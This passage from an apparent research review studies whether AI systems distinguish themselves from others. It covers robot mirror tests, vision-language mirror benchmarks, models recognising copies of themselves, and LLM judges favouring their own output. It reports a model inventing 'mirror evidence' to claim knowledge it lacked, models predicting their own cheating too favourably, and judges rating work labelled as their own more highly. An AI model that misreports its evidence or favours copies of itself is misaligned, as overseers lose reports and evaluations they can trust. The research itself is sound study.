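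Many parts of the network indicated what was true. Most revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. A classifier using only the facts could not do this, because it would be right only when Noor saw the swap, which gives 50% accuracy if both versions are equally common.

The researchers then steered the model along a direction pointing from cases where Noor was right towards cases where she believed a false statement. Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while a random direction left it at 33%, so the model's answers depend on these activations. However, accuracy on questions about true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%.

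*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended this work to a model that processes video. In a simple grid world, many of the model's attention heads, which move information between positions, carried information about a character's belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that representations of other people's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt, while representations of the all-knowing reader's view are more stable.

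These studies show that a model can represent a character's belief separately from the facts of a story. Zhu, Zhang and Wang treat the all-knowing view as the model's own belief, but any attentive reader would hold the same view. The model takes no actions in the story, so the experiments can't show whether it represents its own actions and other agents' actions in the same way.

Testing for a shared code in a language model requires a strict control for similar inputs, because another agent's message can contain the same words the model would write. Researchers could train a decoder on the model's activations just before it writes a request to rerun the tests, then apply the decoder to its activations just before other agents make the same request in different words. If the model uses one code for both, steering its activations along the decoder's direction should change both what it does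 next and its prediction of what the other agent will do.

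## Can robots and vision agents tell their own movements from another's?

Deep Modality Blending Networks could match another robot's pull to one of their own, but they couldn't represent that another agent was acting. Researchers have often studied that missing ability by putting a robot in front of a mirror. The reflection looks like another robot, and the robot has to work out that the movements are its own.

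### Appearance or control

Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe two opposite strategies for a robot to identify its own body in *Robot in the mirror*. In the first, the robot treats its body as whatever is always there, so it learns its own appearance and searches the camera image for it. In the second, the robot treats its body as whatever it can control, so it looks for parts of the image that move when it sends a command. In one early experiment, a robot waved its hand rhythmically and kept only the pixels that moved with the same period as its wrist.

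A robot can recognise its own body by appearance, even while standing still, but this doesn't distinguish it from another robot of the same model. It can also check which movements follow its own motor commands. This test of contingency works even for a body the robot has never seen, but only while the robot is moving. Infants may also rely on contingency when they learn what their own hands look like.

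### Keeping score of the evidence

In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) used control to distinguish a robot's own movements from another's. Their robot, TIAGo, had an arm with seven joints and watched the scene through a single camera.

Before facing a mirror, the robot learned how its arm movements usually change the camera image. It trained a classifier on the state and speed of its joints and the directions of movement in the image. The classifier used these to estimate the probability $p_c$ that the robot's own action caused the movement.

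The robot waves left and right in front of the mirror, with random pauses. At first it can't predict where its hand will appear in the mirror, so it spends up to 20 seconds training a small forward model to predict the hand's position in the image from the joint angles. The model trains only on moments when the classifier attributes the movement to the robot.

The robot then keeps waving and compares each prediction with what it sees. Let $d$ be the distance between the predicted and observed positions, and $\sigma$ the typical size of the forward model's errors. In a simplified version with one dimension, each new image adds this amount to a running total:

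$$L_i = -\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln 2\pi\sigma^2\right) + \ln p_c$$

The first part is the log-probability density of the observed position under the forward model, and the second comes from the classifier. A large error lowers the total, and so does movement that doesn't fit the command. The robot rescales and smooths the total to get its probability of "self".

This total measures only how well "self" explains the images. To turn it into odds, we also need to decide what to expect from someone else. Suppose positions run from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right, $\sigma$ is 0.05, and another robot's hand is equally likely to be anywhere. If we leave out the classifier, each image multiplies the odds of "self" against "other" by

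$$\frac{1}{0.05\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right) \approx 8\exp(-200\,d^2)$$

The odds start at 1. The table compares a mirror image with another robot that makes the same wave more slowly.

| Image | Predicted position | Position in the mirror | Odds of "self" | Position of the other robot's hand | Odds of "self" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 7.4 | 0.32 | 7.4 |
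| 2 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 58 | 0.37 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 279 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

After three images, the odds are 279 to 1 that the mirror image is the robot itself. The odds are about 23 to 1 against the other robot being "self", although its first two positions had favoured "self". The third position reversed the result because the penalty grows with the square of the error, so one large error outweighs several small ones.

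TIAGo classified its reflection as itself in all 100 runs, ten at each of ten positions. It never classified a similar robot or a person facing it as itself. The scenes were easy in one respect, because the method can follow only one moving patch in the image.

### Exact and delayed copies

The second robot made the same movements as the first, but the random pauses put them out of sync. If they had moved in perfect synchrony, the second robot's hand would have been where the first robot's forward model predicted, and each image would have raised the odds as much as the reflection did. Lanillos and colleagues accept that their robot would then mistake the other for itself, and point out that people would also feel in control of an arm that moved exactly in time with their own commands.

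A delay reveals the copy only if the hand moves far enough in that time. In the example, the hand moves 0.15 between images. If a copy lags by one full image, its error is 0.15, and each image divides the odds of "self" by about 11. If it lags by a third of that time, the error is 0.05, and each image still multiplies the odds by 4.8. Images start to count against "self" at an error of about 0.10, so if the hand waved more slowly, a copy could lag for longer and still pass as "self".

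A larger $\sigma$ would hide it too. Lanillos and colleagues found the choice of $\sigma$ crucial, because the robot has to tolerate its own noise without accepting someone else's movements as its own. With their settings, the robot didn't mistake a person who tried to copy it for itself, and any small delay or difference lowered the probability of "self".

But a robot's own movements can also appear late, for example when it watches itself over a slow video link. The forward model would probably reject that image, because it predicts the hand's position from the current joint angles. A model that also received earlier angles could learn the delay, but it would then also accept the image of another robot that copied the first one with the same constant delay.

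Random pauses help a robot tell its own movements from those of a copier that has to see a movement before repeating it. They don't help if a second robot runs the same program with the same random numbers and starts at the same moment. The movements then contain no information about which robot is which, as with the outputs of two copies of a language model given the same input. The first robot would need a signal that comes only from its own body, such as a touch on its arm.

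When a person's or another robot's hand was in view during the experiments, TIAGo sometimes moved its own arm in a similar way, as if imitating it, though this was unplanned. The robot's controller reduces prediction error both by revising its estimate of where the arm is and by moving the arm, so a forward model for recognising its own movements could also lead the robot to match someone else's.

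### Engineering a robot to pass the mark test

In the best-known mirror test, researchers secretly put a spot of colour on an animal's or infant's face, show it a mirror and watch whether it touches the spot. Gordon Gallup introduced this test for chimpanzees in 1970, and infants pass a similar one at around 20 months.

Hoffmann and colleagues divide the task into three steps. The subject recognises that the figure in the mirror is itself, notices that the mark doesn't belong on its face, and reaches for the mark. They built a version for Nao, a small humanoid robot, and modelled the second step in most detail.

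Their network receives the two angles of the robot's head and predicts a greyscale image of its face. They trained it on 800 mirror images. For each pixel, the robot then calculates how unusual the prediction error is:

$$\text{salience} = \frac{|I-\hat{I}|-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the observed brightness and $\hat{I}$ the predicted one, while $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the error at that pixel. In an invented example, an eye pixel that is usually off by 0.20, with a variance of 0.04, and is now off by 0.30 has a salience of 2.5. A cheek pixel that is usually off by 0.02, with a variance of 0.001, and is now off by 0.22 has a salience of 200. Without the variance, many parts of the face stood out and the method couldn't isolate the mark.

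The robot treats the most salient patch as the mark. A second network converts the mark's position in the image into angles for five joints of the head and left arm. The researchers trained this network by moving the robot's arm by hand to different places on its face. Two Nao robots with very different faces were trained separately, and both reached for marks this way.

The researchers assumed that the face in the mirror was the robot's own, so the robot never checks this. If another Nao robot with the same face and a sticky note on its forehead stood behind a window, the first robot would probably reach for its own forehead. An animal might similarly mistake its reflection for another animal with a marked face and then check its own face. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this shouldn't count as passing the mirror test.

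In 2015 James Anderson and Gallup objected to robot mirror tests in general, arguing that training or programming a machine to simulate some features of self-recognition doesn't show that its mechanism resembles an animal's. Lanillos and colleagues quote the objection and agree that robots may not recognise themselves as chimpanzees do. They say they are studying the sensory and motor processes that self-recognition builds on, without claiming that the robot is aware of itself.

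Hoffmann and colleagues reply that explaining the process behind the mirror test is more useful than scoring it as a pass or fail. Their model suggests what to measure in infants and animals, such as whether they watch the mark or their hand, whether they reach for the wrong side of the face, and whether touch helps them correct a miss.

This reply works for the steps the robot learns, but not for those its designers supply. The Nao experiment shows one way to detect a mark on a familiar face, but doesn't help explain how an animal comes to treat a reflection as itself. The TIAGo work does address that question, although the designers chose the cue the robot uses and the rule for adding up the evidence.

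### Moving a hand to a mark

In 2026 three groups ran mirror tests on general-purpose systems that were not designed for them. Such systems may fail to perceive the reflection, fail to attribute it to themselves, or attribute it correctly and still act wrongly.

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts the mark test for vision-language models, which receive images as well as text. The model moves a simulated hand in front of a body that faces a mirror and has a mark on it. At each step, the model receives a new image and chooses one of six directions. It succeeds if the hand gets close enough to the mark in at most ten steps more than the minimum.

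The scene stays the same at all four levels of difficulty, but the instructions become less helpful. At level 0, they mention the mirror and include a template for step-by-step reasoning. Level 1 omits the template, level 2 also omits any mention of the mirror, and level 3 also omits the fact that the mark is on the model's own body.

| Success rate | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
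| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 27% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 18 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall success rate, at 17%. Human players with the same views and moves always succeeded, while random moves succeeded 1.5% of the time. The newest models tested date from 2025.

At level 2, the models differ in a way that the success rates don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved closer to the mark on 51% of its steps, about as often as random moves did (49%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on only 27%, and on average it ended about twice as far from the mark as it started. Claude must have been using the picture, because a model that ignored it wouldn't do so much worse than random. Guo and colleagues describe a mistake that would explain this, in which a model treats the body in the mirror as the real one and keeps moving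 the hand towards it.

Claude could control the hand well enough, since it moved closer on 67% of its steps at level 0. Claude therefore seems to have failed at attribution. But it may not have realised that it was looking at a mirror, which is different from failing to recognise itself in one. The scene also contains no other agent that Claude could confuse with itself.

### Finding out one's own colour

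Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) tested attribution more directly in *MIRROR on the Wall*. A vision-language model controls a simulated robot and sees from its viewpoint, but can't see the robot's body directly. It has to find a mirror, work out what colour the body is and go to the cube of that colour. With three cubes, guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

One version of the task had no mirror, in another the model's instructions gave the wrong colour for its robot, and a third added one to six other robots. In the last version, obstacles partly hid the reflection, and the model had to name its colour instead of choosing a cube. The reported rates are consistent with 21 episodes for each model and version.

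| Correct final choice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 90% | 71% | 43% | 52% |
| No mirror | 52% | 14% | 38% | 19% |
| Mirror and false statement | 14% | 43% | 38% | 52% |
| Mirror and other robots | 67% | 67% | 71% | 38% |
| Partly hidden mirror | 48% | 14% | 19% | 24% |

Claude's 52% without a mirror looks suspicious, because it couldn't see its colour. Guessing would get at least 11 of 21 right about 6% of the time, so one such result among eight models could be luck. Claude also claimed to know its colour in all of these episodes. Its instructions were to use "mirror evidence", which may have encouraged it to invent such evidence.

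Few failures came from not finding the mirror. In the basic version, it came into view in 71% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Ministral 3 14B's main problem was completing the task. It saw the mirror in 86% of its 21 episodes and named the right colour at some point in 67%, but it finished only 3 episodes and chose the right cube in 2 (10% of all its episodes).

Claude's performance fell after the false statement for a different reason. It saw the mirror in every episode but named its true colour at any point in only 29% of them. When it had guessed a wrong colour on its own before seeing the mirror, it corrected the mistake afterwards in all 12 cases across the basic version and the version with other robots. When the instructions contained the false colour, it corrected a wrong claim in only 1 of 8 cases. Claude could evidently read its reflection but deferred to the instructions.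 This may result from training models to follow instructions rather than from a weakness in recognising themselves.

The version with other robots comes closest to testing whether a model can recognise its own movements. Ziliotto and colleagues designed it so that a model could find its reflection by moving and watching which figure moved with it. But a correct choice doesn't show that a model did this. It might work out from the geometry which reflection is its own, or choose a robot that happens to have the same colour. The published scores measure whether the mirror came into view, not whether the model tested its movements against it.

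Adding a robot of a different colour that repeats the agent's moves one step later would help to show whether the agent relies on contingency. An agent that does should reject the delayed robot, but start to confuse it with its own reflection as the delay shrinks to zero.

The results with the partly hidden mirror are harder to interpret. The published prompt asks the agent to explore the room and observe the other robots, without asking it to find out its own colour. In most of the failures there, the model never committed to a colour, which may be due to the instructions as much as the poor view.

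### Reflections that look like objects

Robots also need to tell real objects from reflected ones. Later in 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*. Simulated robot arms did eight ordinary tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding clothes, next to one or two upright mirrors or on a mirrored tabletop. The tasks don't require a robot to recognise itself, so failures don't measure self-attribution.

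Four of the systems were trained robot policies, which choose movements from camera images and instructions. The fifth was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that controlled the arms through software tools and received new images after each action. Without mirrors, each of the five succeeded in 61% to 73% of episodes. Averaged over the mirror conditions, success rates fell by 41 to 57 percentage points for the robot policies and by 11 points for Astra (95% interval 1.7 to 20). Astra's result is less certain because it did each task only five times per condition, while the others did each task 15 times.

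An upright mirror is also a solid object in the robot's way, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests for two policies with matte panels of the same size. They report how often a robot failed with the mirror but not with the panel, and the reverse, which is enough to work out the success rate with the panel.

| Policy and number of mirrors or panels | Neither | Matte panel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
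| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one mirror, most of the loss would have occurred with a plain panel too. Reflections matter much more with two mirrors, accounting for 19 of the 53 points WALL-OSS lost and 33 of the 54 Awomo-0.5 lost. Liu and colleagues are right that collisions alone can't explain the losses, but their headline figures for upright mirrors combine the effect of reflections with that of an unfamiliar panel.

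The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, but the researchers did not compare it with another unfamiliar surface. Across three grasping tasks, a policy called VPP2 succeeded in 98% of episodes on the ordinary table and 4% on the mirrored one. In 96% of the mirrored episodes, it closed its gripper on nothing and then lifted the gripper, which it never did on the ordinary table. The policy could still carry out a grasp but chose the wrong place. On real robots, the success rates of two other policies fell from 78% to 28% and from 60% to 10% on a mirrored tabletop.

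Contact may have helped Astra tell objects from reflections, because hitting a mirror shows that there is no reachable object there, which the image alone doesn't show. Astra touched the upright mirrors more often than any other system but lost the least. In a separate test, the systems had to push a T-shaped block away from its own reflection. Astra did this in all 15 attempts, often changing its path after it hit the glass.

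Using a reflection to find a hidden object was harder. Liu and colleagues tested whether robots could cover blocks with cups when the main camera could see some of the cups and blocks only in a mirror. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed the task, even with a hint about the mirror. Under the original instructions, Astra touched the cups in all five episodes but finished the task in only one. The cameras on the robot's wrists could still see some of the objects directly, so Astra may have reached the cups without using the mirror.

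## Do models recognise and favour copies of themselves?

A robot can identify its reflection because the reflection moves whenever the robot does. A copy of a language model acts independently, so another instance has to recognise it by its choices. To do this, a model needs to predict what it would do in the other agent's position and estimate how likely other models are to do the same.

### Which choices identify a copy?

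Suppose a model shares a software project with an agent that has a 20% chance of being a copy. The agent fixes a bug and reruns the tests, as nearly any model would. It then names a temporary file "marmalade", which the model would do fairly often and other models almost never. Each choice multiplies the odds of a copy by the ratio of the two probabilities:

| What the agent does | Probability for the model itself | Probability for other models | Ratio | Chance of a copy, starting from 20% |
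|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the tests | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 20.5% |
| Names the file "marmalade" | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |

The file name is strong evidence because other models pick it much less often than this model does, even though this model would usually pick a different name.

The model's estimate of either probability can be wrong. If other models actually choose "marmalade" 15% of the time, the ratio is 2 and the chance of a copy is only 33%. If the model underestimates its own probability of choosing the name and puts it at 1%, the choice doesn't change its estimate of the chance of a copy. The agent may also have reused the name from an earlier message.

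Different models often make the same choice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how they can do this without communicating, by choosing an option that stands out. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different companies and generations become alike in how they compete but not in how they cooperate. If so, an agent's cooperative choices should reveal more about which model it runs than its competitive choices do.

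### How well do models know their own behaviour?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model was still better than the second at predicting the first model's answers. They took this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that isn't in the training data.

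The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. The training also did not clearly help when a model had to coordinate with itself, which is closer to what recognising a copy requires.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for this kind of result. A model could predict its own behaviour better than another model can without any introspection, because differences in their training data or built-in tendencies may affect what each can predict. For instance, the second model's tendencies might make it harder for that model to learn the first model's tendencies.

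Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, added comparisons that don't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. They tested 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) on nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. Each model predicted such rates for itself and, as a control, for "capable AI agents in general". The researchers then calculated how well the predictions correlated with the model's actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

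| What the model saw | Correlation when asked about itself | Correlation when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves were better predictors, with an average correlation of 0.35. The best predictor was the average behaviour of the other models (0.53).

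To recognise a copy from its self-description, a model needs a description that fits its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. Models' answers about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. A model that used its self-description to look for copies would therefore find that almost every other model matched it about equally well.

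One could object that the models may all behave alike, which would leave them nothing specific to know about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour is specific to one model:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, the share is 44%. The share was only about 4% when measured on which subjects a model finds hard, but about 97% on tests of whether agents follow a policy. Policy violations should therefore identify a copy much better than mistakes on exam questions. But the models' self-predictions were poor on the two policy tests too, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, even when the models saw how each task began. These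 tasks involve long interactions, so part of the difficulty may be forecasting how they will go.

The models also predicted their own behaviour too favourably. On tests where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model that underestimates how often it cheats may fail to recognise a copy of itself that cheats.

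The models may have a little self-knowledge. After the researchers accounted for the other models' average behaviour, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mostly because of two of the nine test sets. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at describing themselves, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest advantage.

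Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described earlier versions of the models.

Binder and colleagues asked models about their answer to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about tendencies across many prompts. Questions about a single prompt may be easier because the model can work out what it would say. It could look for a copy in the same way, by working out what it would do in the other agent's position and comparing that with what the agent does next. This wouldn't require an accurate description of itself, but it would still require information about how other models behave.

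### Telling a model that it faces itself

Two studies from 2025 examined whether models play differently when a prompt identifies their opponent as themselves. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used a public goods game with 20 rounds. In each round, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so a player who contributes $C$ points to a pool of $T$ points ends the round with

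$$(10 - C) + \frac{1.6\,T}{2}$$

Every point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player, so contributing loses points if the opponent's choice is fixed. But if the opponent always makes the same choice as the player, each gets 16 points when both contribute everything and 10 when both contribute nothing. A model that expects to play an exact copy of itself therefore has a reason to contribute.

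In the first two experiments, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. Long and Teplica told each model either that its opponent was "another AI agent" or, falsely, that its opponent was a model with its own name. They also told each player to prioritise either the common good ("collective") or its own payoff ("selfish"), or just to follow the rules. Contributions changed significantly in 5 or 6 of the nine pairings of these instructions, by about 4 points at most in the first experiment.

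The table shows how much average contributions changed when the prompt gave the opponent the model's own name.

| Model | Both collective, first experiment | Both collective, second experiment | Both selfish, first experiment | Both selfish, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
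| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, collective players contributed less when they thought they were playing themselves, and selfish players contributed more. (One sentence in the paper has selfish pairs contributing less too, but that contradicts the paper's averages and conclusion.) In the second experiment, most changes were smaller than one point, and some went in the opposite direction.

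The researchers had reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models of their opponent in every round and stopped asking for their reasoning. They made these changes together, so we can't tell what weakened the effect. The reminders may have mattered, because Sonnet sometimes commented on them. In one game it noted that it had received its seventh reminder.

The prompts also differed in two ways, since only one named a specific model and that model was the player itself. If GPT-4o plays differently against "GPT-4o" than against "another AI agent", it may be reacting to a well-known name rather than to playing itself. The researchers could have tested for this by adding a third condition in which they told GPT-4o it was playing Claude.

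Being told that an opponent is a copy is also different from recognising one. In Long and Teplica's first experiment, some contributions already differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round, before the models had seen any moves. The opponents weren't copies, so a model that could recognise its own play had 20 rounds to notice that it had been misinformed, but the models seldom wrote anything about playing themselves.

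The third experiment used real copies. Four instances of the same model played together, again with or without the model's name in the prompt. Of 12 comparisons, 7 were significant. Collective Sonnet players contributed up to almost 2.5 points more when the prompt named the opponents as Sonnet, although in the first two experiments the name had slightly lowered their contributions.

This experiment also indirectly tests whether models recognise their copies without being told. If they gradually did, the unnamed games should come to resemble the named ones. In the neutral Sonnet games, the two groups converged, but the named group moved towards the level of the unnamed group. This looks more like the instruction losing its influence than like recognition. The test is weak because the players saw only the total contributions, not who had contributed what.

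*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a game in which every player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. If you expect the others to guess randomly, with an average of 50, your best guess is 33. If you expect them to guess 33, your best guess is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects its opponents to reason through many steps.

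Kim gave 28 models prompts that described their opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times under each prompt. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans, by an average of 15.6 points. The words "like you" lowered their guesses by only another 1.2 points on average. Twelve of these 21 models usually guessed 0 under both AI descriptions, so "like you" could not lower their typical guess.

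Kim calls the 21 models self-aware and concludes that they rank themselves as more rational than other AI models. But a model could meet the criterion for self-awareness even if it treated opponents described as "like you" the same as other AI models. The classification therefore mainly shows that a model expects AI models to reason further than humans. The phrase "like you" could also simply suggest that the opponents are especially capable.

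A lower guess doesn't show that a model predicts what its copies will do, either. If all players were copies that guessed the same number, they would tie whatever number they chose, so playing against exact copies gives a model no reason to guess 0 instead of 20. The models' guesses make more sense as estimates of how skilled their opponents are.

### Can a model identify a copy from its moves?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a model identified a copy of itself from the copy's moves without being told. In some related tests, models have inferred other things about a player. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), GPT-4o mini, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet watched a game of rock, paper, scissors and guessed each player's strategy, such as choosing paper half the time or countering the opponent's recent habits. To recognise a copy, a model would also have to compare the strategy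 with its own.

Models may find it hard even to infer an opponent's strategy. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tests whether they can use information about an opponent and whether they can infer it from the opponent's moves. It is easier to show that they can use such information when it is supplied than that they can infer it. This is another reason not to treat a model's reaction to being told it faces a copy as evidence that it could have recognised the copy unaided.

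Kim's results show how much the choice of game would matter. When the prompt mentioned other AI models, 13 of the 28 models had a median guess of 0. Suppose each model always guessed its median, and an opponent was equally likely to be any of the 28. If GPT-5, whose median was 0, saw its opponent guess 0, the chance that the opponent was a copy would rise only from 1 in 28 to 1 in 13. GPT-3.5, the only model with a median of 50, could identify a copy from a single guess. Real guesses vary, so GPT-3.5 would need to see more than one. But a weak player with an unusual habit would still be much easier to identify than a strong player that makes the standard move.

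### Do judges favour their own work?

Developers often use language models to judge answers written by language models. When a judge rates its own model's output, it is usually rating the work of a copy, since the text comes from a separate session. The judge shows self-preference if it rates this text higher than equally good text by others.

Panickssery and colleagues found that the more accurately a fine-tuned model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This suggests that LLM judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In the same year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed instead that judges prefer any text with low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. This would favour their own text because it usually has low perplexity for them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026)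 describes this explanation as a familiarity effect.

One could test whether familiarity or recognition explains the preference by having the judge rate texts by other authors that it finds as predictable as its own. Suppose a judge gives its own summary 6 out of 7 and gives 5 to an equally good but less predictable summary by another model. It then rates a third summary, also by another model, that is as good and as predictable as its own. If familiarity explains the difference, the third summary should get a 6. If recognition does, it should get a 5, unless the judge mistakes it for its own, so we would also have to ask the judge who wrote it.

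Some results are consistent with judges favouring text because it is familiar to them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' ratings with those of outside models and found that the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data both affect self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) looks for favouritism towards a judge's model family in tests where no judge rates its own output, and cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly to them. Familiarity could explain that preference, because similar models are likely to write text that is predictable to the judge. But recognition could also explain it if a judge mistakes a similar model's text for its own.

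### How much is left after controlling for quality?

Both explanations assume that the judge is biased towards its own answers. But a judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, or by chance because it can't tell which answer is correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems.

The experiment used questions that the judge had answered worse than another model, for example by getting a maths problem wrong, so choosing its own answer was a mistake. It measured how likely the judge was to make this mistake, then measured again after replacing the judge's answer with a different model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge is just bad at these questions, it should choose the two inferior answers equally often. Only the difference between the two measurements counts as self-preference.

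The results varied widely between models. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 62% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 43%, a self-preference of 19 points. Llama 3.1 8B chose both its own and other models' wrong answers with a probability of 36%, so it showed no self-preference on these questions. Across nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, accounting for how often models chose other models' wrong answers removed about 90% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments.

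Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the summary tests of Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often, so by this measure they were biased against their own work. Each test used only 59 to 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior. Two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad, so the other models' summaries may have been better than the judges' own. The result also doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding about fine-tuned models, because it concerns GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without that fine-tuning.

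The remaining 10% needs an explanation, especially since larger models often show more of it. A judge that wrongly thinks the answer is B will prefer an answer that says B over one that wrongly says D, even if it doesn't recognise the first as its own. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this by using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise, so a shared mistake doesn't seem to explain everything. But they did not match the answers for predictability, so the remaining preference could come from either familiarity or recognition.

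### Removing the style and changing the label

Chae and colleagues removed the effect of style by having models judge choices that contained no writing of their own. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each selected 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and each did this 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a scale from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

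Each model's selections followed a recognisable pattern, and a simple classifier that compared selections identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best.

The researchers therefore used a statistical model to account for how good each model's selections were and how generous each judge was. A small preference of 0.18 points remained. Most of it came from two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores, and without them the preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. There was also no significant overall effect in an analysis that kept all ten judges but let the preference differ between them. The preference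 varied a lot between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean each judge was neutral.

This supports the idea that self-preference in ordinary text depends on wording or quality. It doesn't show whether wording matters because the model finds it familiar or because the model recognises it as its own, since taking away the model's own sentences removes the usual cues for both.

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues varied what they told the judges about authorship. They paired each judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had previously rated about equally. They labelled each selection as "your own selection" in some trials and as the work of "another language model" in others. The average rating was about 4.9 with the first label and about 4.5 with the second. The actual author made a difference of at most 0.02 points to the average. All ten judges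 gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own.

Earlier studies used real model names, which can trigger a model's bias for or against a particular company. Chae and colleagues avoided this, but their labels may still have introduced a bias unrelated to the difference between self and other. A judge might mark down the work of "another language model" because of a bias against language models in general. A third label, such as "a human editor", would help test this.

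The experiment provides good evidence for one part of the recognition explanation, that a judge rates work higher because it believes the work is its own. In the unlabelled test, the judges showed no overall preference, although a classifier could identify the author from their selections about half the time. A judge in a shared project could therefore favour a copy's work because of a name in the log, even if it could not have recognised the copy without that name.

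## Which training methods link producing and perceiving?

Any link a language model has between writing text and reading text must come from its training. Some training methods feed the model's own outputs back to it as later inputs, and those outputs may also have consequences, such as a reward. Others only give the model examples of people or other models doing the task it is meant to learn.

### What each stage of training supplies

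Pretraining trains a network on text it did not produce. So does *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which uses example answers and usually trains the network to predict only the assistant's turn.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, raising the probability of the answer that a judge preferred relative to the other. Developers usually collect the answers in advance, so the model doesn't write anything during training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes an answer token by token and reads its own earlier tokens as it goes. A program then checks the result, for example against a known solution, and training makes successful answers more likely.

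| Training stage | Own outputs return as inputs | Outputs have consequences | Matching outputs by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No | No | Yes, from many authors |
| SFT | No | No | Yes, as example answers |
| DPO | Not during training | No | Yes, as better and worse answers |
| RLVR | Yes | Yes, a reward | Not usually |

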